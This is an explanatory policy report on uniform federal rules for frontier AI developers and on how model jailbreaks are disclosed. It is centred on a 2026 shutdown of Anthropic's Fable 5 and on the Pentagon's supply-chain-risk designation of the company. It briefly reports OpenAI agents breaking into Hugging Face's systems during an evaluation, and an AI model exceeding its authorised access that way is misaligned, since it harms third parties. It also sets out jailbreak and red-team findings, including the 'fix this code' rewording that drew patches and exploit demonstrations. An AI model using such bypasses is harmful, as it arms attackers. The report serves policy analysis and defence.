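# Uniform federal rules for frontier AI developers and the reporting of model vulnerabilities in the United States

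## Background: frontier models, their vulnerabilities and the federal bodies involved

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American examples, though each law or bill sets its own threshold. Their models are general-purpose, and one that writes software well can usually also find flaws in other people's software. Proposals for uniform federal rules would replace a mixture of voluntary agreements, executive orders and state laws with a single set of duties for all such companies. Such rules also need a procedure for cases where a researcher discovers a way around a model's protections that a hostile foreign state could also use. Government and industry had no agreed procedure when such a case arose in June 2026.

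The worry is mostly about computer security. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, cite a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that examines frontier models. The institute found that Anthropic's model Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take humans 20 hours. By September OpenAI had placed its own model Astra at "Critical", the top level of its risk scale for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Defenders want the same ability so that they can find the flaws first. Developers therefore try to sell the model while withholding some of its capabilities from most users.

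### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Safeguards are measures that keep a model from giving dangerous help. Developers use several together because each one sometimes fails.

The innermost safeguard is refusal training. In the GPT-5.5 system card, the safety document that accompanies the release, OpenAI describes training the model to refuse requests that clearly enable harm, such as deploying malware or stealing credentials. Safety classifiers form a layer around the model. They are smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. GPT-5.5 has two tiers of classifiers: a fast one that only detects whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity, and a slower one that identifies the kind of help the model is giving and blocks high-risk kinds.

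Anthropic uses a similar arrangement. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that reads the model's internal activity while it writes and needs very little computation. It passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier that needs more. A false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computing time, so the developer can set that stage to flag exchanges more readily. In a month's trial on real traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

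Developers use access controls to decide who gets which version of a model. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program gives verified defenders help that ordinary accounts cannot get. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. Finally, developers monitor what accounts have done. OpenAI can restrict or ban an account that crosses its risk thresholds, though it concedes that this is a coarse tool that will affect some legitimate security work.

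That last difficulty affects every layer. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their own systems, do much of what criminals do. Anthropic points out that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with whose permission. A classifier usually cannot tell this from a conversation. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

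A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Jailbreaks are the best-known kind of model vulnerability, a term that also covers weaknesses in the systems around the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaks by how far they reach. A minor jailbreak reaches only into the safety margin and obtains something that was probably harmless anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

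People use "universal" loosely when describing jailbreaks, which matters when they quote test results. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reserves the word for a technique that works across many different requests, potentially in unrelated domains. Cunningham and colleagues apply it within a single domain, so a jailbreak that is "universal" in their sense may get a model to answer any request about hacking while leaving its biology safeguards intact.

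### How much the safeguards withstand

In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, reported on a test of the classifiers that guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, looked for one technique that would draw detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After some 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, nobody had found a technique that drew answers to all eight with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. CNAS describes this result as a first.

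One attack, which took 30 hours to find, came fairly close to a universal jailbreak, getting answers to more than five of the eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues classify it as a "high-risk vulnerability" instead, but it would arguably qualify as universal under the definition in their own footnote, which requires a jailbreak to work consistently on a majority of the target questions in a domain. The same kind of testing had also found no jailbreak that got answers to every question from an earlier version of the system, but experts outside the bounty program then broke that version with automated tools and a good deal of effort.

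A few months later, UK AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. The jailbreak drew forbidden content on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including in sessions where the model worked as an agent, using software tools to carry out a series of steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. By OpenAI's own account, the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other external testing.

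The 1,700-hour and six-hour figures come from different kinds of tests, so their ratio does not show how much stronger one company's safeguards were. The 1,700 hours are the combined time of all the testers, who worked on weapons questions. The six hours are the time specialists spent on cyber questions, where the line between permitted and forbidden help is much harder to draw.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, offers a fairer comparison. UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, but needed more than seven hours and a new technique for the second. Investment in safeguards evidently makes systems much harder to attack. Still, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system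 it had tested, and it saw much less progress outside biology. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, so more capable models were not necessarily better protected.

Newer models have not broken this pattern. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, reports that UK AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and had extended it to longer agentic work within days. Anthropic wrote at the end of June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of that family of models. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, the share of requests refused rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the family, to 91.5% for Astra. That is a big improvement, but only on attacks OpenAI already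 knew about. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining 8.5% and any new attacks.

### Where a model flaw parts from a software bug

Vulnerabilities in AI models have little in common with conventional software vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in code. In the simple case, conventional software fails the same way each time it gets the same input, and its maker rewrites the faulty lines, tests the repair and releases it.

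A model's behavior is probabilistic. The same prompt may fail nine times and work on the tenth, so the person reporting a jailbreak can demonstrate only a success rate, and the developer can only lower it. Anthropic, for example, trained a new classifier against the bypass that researchers had reported in Fable 5 and said it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

A model also has no faulty lines of code to rewrite. A model or a classifier learns from examples roughly where permitted requests end and forbidden ones begin. CNAS explains that better examples make this boundary more accurate, but no system generalizes perfectly from its examples, and an attacker needs to find only one error. Anthropic says that making any model fully robust is probably impossible. Fixing a model therefore means something like making its safeguards hard to get past.

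Fixing a jailbreak also inconveniences legitimate users. Anthropic's new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Because the safeguards also interfere with benign use, OpenAI lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Developers deciding whether to patch a jailbreak therefore have to consider how many legitimate users will lose a feature they rely on, which isn't a concern with most software patches.

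Developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so a jailbreak that works on one developer's model may well work on a rival's. A rival's model may also give the same answer without a jailbreak. In its own tests after the June report, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. If that is right, fixing the flaw in Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers. Capability gain, meaning what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools already available, is therefore a central term in Anthropic's draft severity scale.

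Open-weight models are those whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public, so anyone can download them. The developer cannot patch the downloaded copies because it does not host them. UK AISI notes that basic techniques cheaply remove the models' refusals of harmful requests.

### Coordinated disclosure, and what counts as an incident

Over several decades, the software security field has developed a process for outsiders to report flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, the maker confirms and fixes the flaw, and the details are published after the fix or at an agreed time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days by default to fix a flaw. The private period keeps attackers from learning of the flaw before users can protect themselves, and the deadline pressures the maker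 to fix it promptly. If a flaw affects many products or the two sides cannot agree, a neutral coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can step in.

The practice relies on some shared conventions. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a catalog number for one flaw that all scanners and advisories can use. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library that a great deal of business software contained. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. The score depends on whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs a password or a victim's click, and what the attacker can then read, alter or shut down. Log4Shell scored 10. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a product's maker receives reports and publishes advisories, and a second, ISO/IEC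 30111, covers how the maker investigates and repairs the flaw in between.

AI models can find vulnerabilities for this system to handle. During one evaluation, Astra discovered two previously unknown software flaws and used them in an attack, and OpenAI said it was disclosing both to the software's maintainers. The ordinary procedure suits flaws like these, but it is less suited to a jailbreak that lets a stranger make Astra hunt for them. A CVE entry normally identifies a product and a version, but a developer can retrain the classifiers around a hosted model at any time without changing the model's name. CVSS mainly measures damage to the flawed system and the systems attached to it, whereas a jailbreak may leave the model unharmed and damage an unrelated company's network. Publishing a jailbreak also does less good than publishing a software flaw, because users of a hosted model have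 no patch to install. It would still let rival developers check their own models and let outsiders check whether the fix works.

Disclosure procedures handle vulnerability reports, which give notice that something could be exploited, whether or not anyone has done so. An incident report gives notice that harm, unauthorized access or loss of control has occurred or is imminent. The researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 had found a vulnerability. An incident occurred the following month, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation.

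Vulnerabilities and incidents call for nearly opposite handling. Few people should see a vulnerability report before the fix, since any reader could leak it, but an incident needs prompt disclosure because victims stay exposed until they hear about it. A vulnerability can also become an incident overnight if the developer's logs show that somebody is already using the technique. Federal law does not fully separate the two either, because the statutory definition of a "significant incident" that Ball and Frazier quote includes events *likely* to result in demonstrable harm to national security or the economy. They think the mass release of a model with heightened cyber capabilities would probably meet that definition, even before any attack had occurred.

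### The federal bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests frontier models that developers submit voluntarily. The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in Commerce, can issue binding orders. It administers export controls, the rules on which technology may go to foreign countries and foreign nationals. Commerce used these controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic then took the model offline for everyone.

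The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's classified systems. It is probably the agency best placed to learn whether a foreign state already has a given technique. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks, helps the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and sponsors the CVE program. When a significant incident has occurred or is imminent, a Cyber Response and Recovery Fund can pay for work such as malware analysis and network protection. The National Cyber Director, in the White House, advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates policy among the agencies.

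## The Fable 5 shutdown of June 2026, step by step

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and did not regain it until July 1. Much of the public record comes from unnamed officials and people close to Anthropic who spoke to reporters while the two sides were still negotiating. The order of the main events is fairly certain, but accounts differ on who warned whom and how clearly.

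### Distrust over Mythos, April to early June

Some officials already distrusted Anthropic over who had access to Mythos, the model behind Fable 5. As Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI*, the company first gave Mythos to 12 American technology and financial firms in April, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair flaws in their own software before attackers found them. Anthropic then added about 40 US software companies in consultation with security agencies, and later sent the government a list of 111 more organizations, many of them overseas.

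The administration approved that list. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more organizations, according to a Washington Post story relayed by Herrera and Nolan. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that it was SK Telecom, in a story AI News reposted as *The Korean telecom giant at the center of Anthropic's Mythos controversy* (2026). SK Telecom denies any link with China. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it had threatened Anthropic with export controls over this access about two weeks before Fable 5's troubles. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut the firm off without needing a threat.

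The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, Amazon's finding gave officials an opportunity to do what part of the government already wanted. Gizmodo's *The White House was reportedly ready to go after Claude Mythos* cautions that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also Amazon's executive chairman.

Before the June order, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The administration had labeled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the administration's former AI czar, denies that this dispute had anything to do with the order.

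### June 9: a release with disputed approval

Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, in a report Dawn carried as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Another person close to the company made a weaker claim in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), saying that Anthropic had notified the government several times and nobody had objected. The difference between approval and a lack of objection matters for judging whether Anthropic defied anyone.

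Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June 2 executive order, which set up voluntary government testing of frontier models. But the testing process did not exist yet, and the blogger thezvi notes in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that it was not due until July 31. Anthropic could not have gone through it on June 9, though it could have waited until the process was ready.

### What Amazon's researchers found

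Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, supplies much of its computing power and was in the first group of Mythos partners. It is unclear why Amazon tested Fable 5. A source told WIRED that Amazon routinely tests models that run on its systems, while an anonymous source told thezvi that the White House had asked Amazon to run the test.

Amazon has not released the paper. Most public information about it comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake, and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security firm Luta Security. Moussouris helped write the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, and she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She read the paper at Anthropic's request. In a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes, she says that Anthropic is not paying her.

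Moussouris describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with flaws already listed in the public CVE catalog and wrote new code with planted flaws. They gave both to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, an older Anthropic line. Fable 5 declined a request to look for security problems in the code. When the researchers changed the wording to "fix this code," they got patches. They then turned the output, in several manual steps, into scripts that tested whether the patches worked.

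Anthropic later said that in one case Fable 5 produced code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris does not mention this in those terms, but the two accounts may well refer to the same thing. A common way to test a patch is to run the attack and confirm that it fails, and the same script demonstrates the exploit when run against the unpatched program.

The technique could help an attacker because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). According to thezvi, an attacker would give Fable 5 someone else's code, ask for a repair, and compare the two versions to locate the weakness. The attacker would still have to build most of the attack alone.

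Fable 5 refused a request in one wording but did much the same work in another, which by the usual definition is a jailbreak, though apparently a slight one. Anthropic calls the technique a bypass that reached a behavior in its safety margin. Moussouris denies that it was a guardrail bypass, because finding, fixing and testing are routine work for defenders. The substantive disagreement is about how much the technique would help an attacker.

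Anthropic responded by running other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic lists, including the smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the single exploit demonstration. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said the technique did not let anyone give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon did not claim it did. Only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous chains of attacks.

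This comparison is good evidence that the demonstrated results were nothing special, but weaker evidence about the technique. Some of the flaws were already public and others had been planted, so the material may have been too easy to separate a strong model from a weak one. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argues that the bypass breached the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities, and that such a breach is serious by nature. thezvi restates the worry as being about the harm the bypass could enable, even though its results so far have been harmless.

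He also proposes an experiment that could settle the matter. It would use real, unpatched code in which Mythos found an exploitable flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 missed. Someone would attack the code with Fable 5 and the "fix this code" technique, without knowing where to look, and others would try with the weaker models. If Fable 5 did no better, the technique would offer no capability gain. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its published account does not describe such a trial. An official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, but Axios reports no results from them.

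### June 11 and 12: from a phone call to an order

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding first, and promptly, according to Herrera and Nolan, though Kahn writes that the date is unclear. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy described the jailbreak to Bessent the same day and said he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of all companies' frontier models.

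Other reporters heard different versions, which thezvi collects. The Financial Times dated Jassy's conversation to Friday and understood that he had raised general concerns about frontier models, not a specific complaint about Anthropic. A White House official told WIRED that the call was on Friday but was about Fable 5's vulnerabilities. Another source said that Jassy had first tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and got no answer. Amazon does not discuss such conversations. If the Financial Times is right, a general concern became an accusation against one product as it was passed between people who had not done the research.

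Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. It does not name them or say whether they had found anything themselves. They may have been repeating Amazon's concern, so the number of callers is a poor measure of how strong the evidence was.

On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Amodei at President Trump's direction. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Lutnick said Anthropic had to resolve the issue fast and that a letter imposing export controls was on its way. Anthropic logged the letter's arrival at 5:21 p.m. Eastern. The letter required the company to get a license before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available in any foreign country or to any foreign national anywhere. It relied on a 2018 export control law, a use of the law that many lawyers question.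 Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

Export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export (a "deemed export") even inside the United States, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. When Amodei called back that evening and said the letter meant the model could not remain available, Lutnick replied that this was the letter's purpose.

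Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to Reuters, Lutnick did write that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models. This identifies the possible attackers, but an engineer would need to know the technique to fix the problem.

### How much warning Anthropic had

According to the government, Anthropic had plenty of chances. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. Sacks wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or take the model down, that Amodei refused, and that officials then acted "reluctantly." Politico described a 24-hour effort to persuade the company that involved Bessent, Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to NDTV's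 *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes another Politico passage that describes the controls as "a last resort."

A source at Anthropic gave a much more abrupt account, in which the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, said there was a "national security threat," and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, with no further details. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* places the 90 minutes after the evening letter. That is probably a mistake, since Axios puts the deadline before the letter, as do Herrera and Nolan.

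According to Axios, Amazon called officials on Thursday night. The letter arrived late on Friday afternoon, less than 24 hours later, so the 24 hours Politico reports cannot all have been negotiation with Anthropic. That figure presumably includes the time officials spent talking to one another.

Anthropic knew about the flaw before the order. It had asked Moussouris to assess the paper before the government imposed the controls, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. But it may not have known that the White House considered the bypass Amazon had found an emergency. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's first position was that "this is not a real issue." The source close to the company said it never refused to resolve the problem. Both could be honest descriptions of the same call if Anthropic spent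 Friday morning arguing that the finding was minor while officials believed they were giving a last warning.

thezvi argues that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and made its case afterwards, even though he thinks there was no jailbreak and the order was absurd.

The administration had also heard its critics' main point, that other models could do the same, but did not accept that this made Fable 5 safe to leave up. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar Mythos had set. This reasoning implies that a weak guardrail matters more when it restricts more dangerous capabilities. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether this technique reached any of those capabilities.

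### The security researchers' letter

On Sunday, June 14, Stamos and other security professionals published an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections," asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. More than 80 people signed it that day, and by Monday Kahn counted about 100 signers from companies including Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom and Google.

The experts quoted in SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good." They said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi could do the kind of code review that Amazon had obtained. They added that Fable 5's protections had been so strict that security people joked about them on launch day. They also argued that taking the best tools from defenders while adversaries advanced was itself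 dangerous.

The signers' expertise lends weight to their statements about everyday defensive work and about what other models could already do. They were less well placed to judge the finding itself. Moussouris, one of the signers, wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the paper.

Her role became a grievance. A source told Axios that Anthropic had enlisted an expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat," and that Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official whom Trump had fired, had then publicly praised her. Her politics have no bearing on the paper's contents, but officials who already distrusted Anthropic could easily dismiss her because she was the only outside reviewer and Anthropic had picked her.

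### June 14 to July 1: the talks and the fix

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. Herrera and Nolan write that these first talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Meanwhile, British Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British nationals and companies, but the administration refused. By Thursday, June 18, Politico had reported work on a deal that would restore access and set up a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks.

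According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic at first wanted to prove that it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning. CAISI and the NSA judged the changes insufficient, and Anthropic made more. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, reviewed the models' behavior under stress line by line with government specialists. The White House science office, Cairncross and the Treasury's chief information officer also took part. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 was on hold, could not tell what standard the two sides were working toward.

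Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it has fewer safeguards. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*). The exemption covered listed organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out that it did not address Fable 5. This order makes some sense, because Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to a short list of known organizations, while Fable 5 was for the public. But it also suggests that the government could have exempted those partners on June 12 and spared them two weeks without the model.

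On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them, according to the text quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

The main technical change was the new classifier, which by Anthropic's figures blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own comparison. If that comparison is sound, the classifier added little security, because a blocked user may get much the same help from the older model unless its own safeguards block the request.

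It also raised the number of false alarms in everyday coding, though Anthropic has not said by how much. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The false alarms support her second prediction. The 99% figure is evidence against the first, although it covers only the specific technique in Amazon's paper and not other ways of phrasing the request.

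Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This appears to conflict with the official's statement that CAISI had found the first fixes inadequate. Both statements may be true, since safeguards can be very strong in general and still fail against one known technique. But this account of CAISI's verdict comes from Anthropic, which has a strong incentive to quote only the favorable part.

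### Where a procedure was missing

- Amazon had no designated office to tell. Its finding entered government through a conversation about another subject and went to the Treasury, which does not test models or administer export controls.
- Nobody had agreed what a report must contain. A comparison with weaker models came from Anthropic after the order, when it could have accompanied the finding from the start.
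- Government and industry had no common scale of severity, so Anthropic could call the jailbreak minor and Sacks could call it serious without either breaking any rule. Work on such a scale began only afterwards.
- No neutral reviewer was on call. Anthropic chose Moussouris, and the government has not explained how its own tests related to the decision.
- The government had no set form for a warning. A written notice stating the technique, the requested action and the deadline would have removed most of the dispute about Friday.
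- No office clearly led. Bessent, Lutnick and Cairncross all dealt with Anthropic, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports a clash between Bessent and Cairncross. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that the order had undergone no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).
- Officials had no agreed steps between asking Anthropic to act and imposing a license requirement on every foreign user. They worked out the exemption for known partners two weeks later.
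- Nobody checked rival models under the same rule, although Jassy had told Bessent that his concern extended to all of them.
- The order set no test for getting the models back. Anthropic had to keep changing its safeguards until CAISI, the NSA and a series of agency heads were satisfied.

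## Deciding which developers are covered and what equal treatment means

The June order applied to two models from one company. Whether that was unfair depends on what uniform treatment means, and it can mean at least three things. The first is one rule for which developers are covered, which Congress or an agency writes in general terms before anyone knows which company it will cover next. The second is one test for the evidence, so that if a jailbreak makes one lab's model too dangerous to sell, a jailbreak with the same effect makes a rival's model too dangerous as well. The third is one procedure, which gives every developer the same notice, time to answer, range of possible measures and route of appeal.

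A regime can have one of these without the others. For example, a law might cover every lab above a fixed size and still let an official decide case by case what counts as dangerous. Uniform treatment can also produce unequal outcomes. The official who told Axios that rival models did not pass the bar Mythos had set was in effect claiming that the government had applied one test and got different results. If that claim is true, the government had a good reason to restrict Anthropic alone. But it has published neither the test nor the results, so outsiders cannot check.

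### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Much more of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is on the record because it went to court. The dispute concerned the label "supply chain risk," which lets the Defense Department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Congress created one version of this power in 2010 because it feared that a globalized technology industry left military systems open to attack.

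The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall the Pentagon asked for a contract permitting "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

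On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. The written reasons came later, in a four-page memorandum from Under Secretary Emil Michael dated March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The next morning Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on a contract.

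Michael warned in his memorandum about hidden biases, backdoors, and the risk that Anthropic would disable Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was a loss of trust, which the government attributed to the company's hostility in the press and criticism of Pentagon policy.

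Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech, denied the company due process before the penalties took effect, and violated the 2010 statute. She also accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes. Equal treatment does not require a customer to buy from every developer. But Hegseth did more than choose a vendor when he told private companies whom they could deal with on unrelated work, and the government needs a general rule for using that kind of power.

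Thayer (2026), defending the government for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the judge gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. Commanders do need to know before an operation whether a tool will work. But the Pentagon could have met that need by replacing the tool, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the changeover.

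### The latest ruling

Hegseth had also used a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic challenged the FASCSA designation separately in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused to suspend the designation in April, heard argument in May and upheld it by two votes to one on September 25.

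The wording of the two laws helps explain the different results. The 2010 statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while FASCSA requires only that a person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that such manipulation still requires malice, but the majority disagreed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Gregory Katsas added that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorized by contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she did not think the law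 covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions."

The courts also disagree about why Hegseth acted. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority found no causal connection between Anthropic's speech and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations. There is evidence for both views. Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term, and he would presumably have dropped it if Anthropic had signed. But Michael's memorandum lists the company's conduct in the press among the things that raised the risk, which is hard to explain if speech played no part.

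For now the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and may bar contractors from using it in defense work, though the ruling does not shut Anthropic out of the rest of the government. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the order as an active requirement despite the California judgment. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

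### Which kind of uniformity was missing

In January, Hegseth had set a general rule of sorts by ordering Pentagon officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. On this account, Anthropic stood out because it rejected a term that applied to every vendor. That is a fair answer to the charge that the Pentagon singled Anthropic out from the start, but it does not justify the remedy, because a vendor that rejects a standard term ordinarily just loses the contract.

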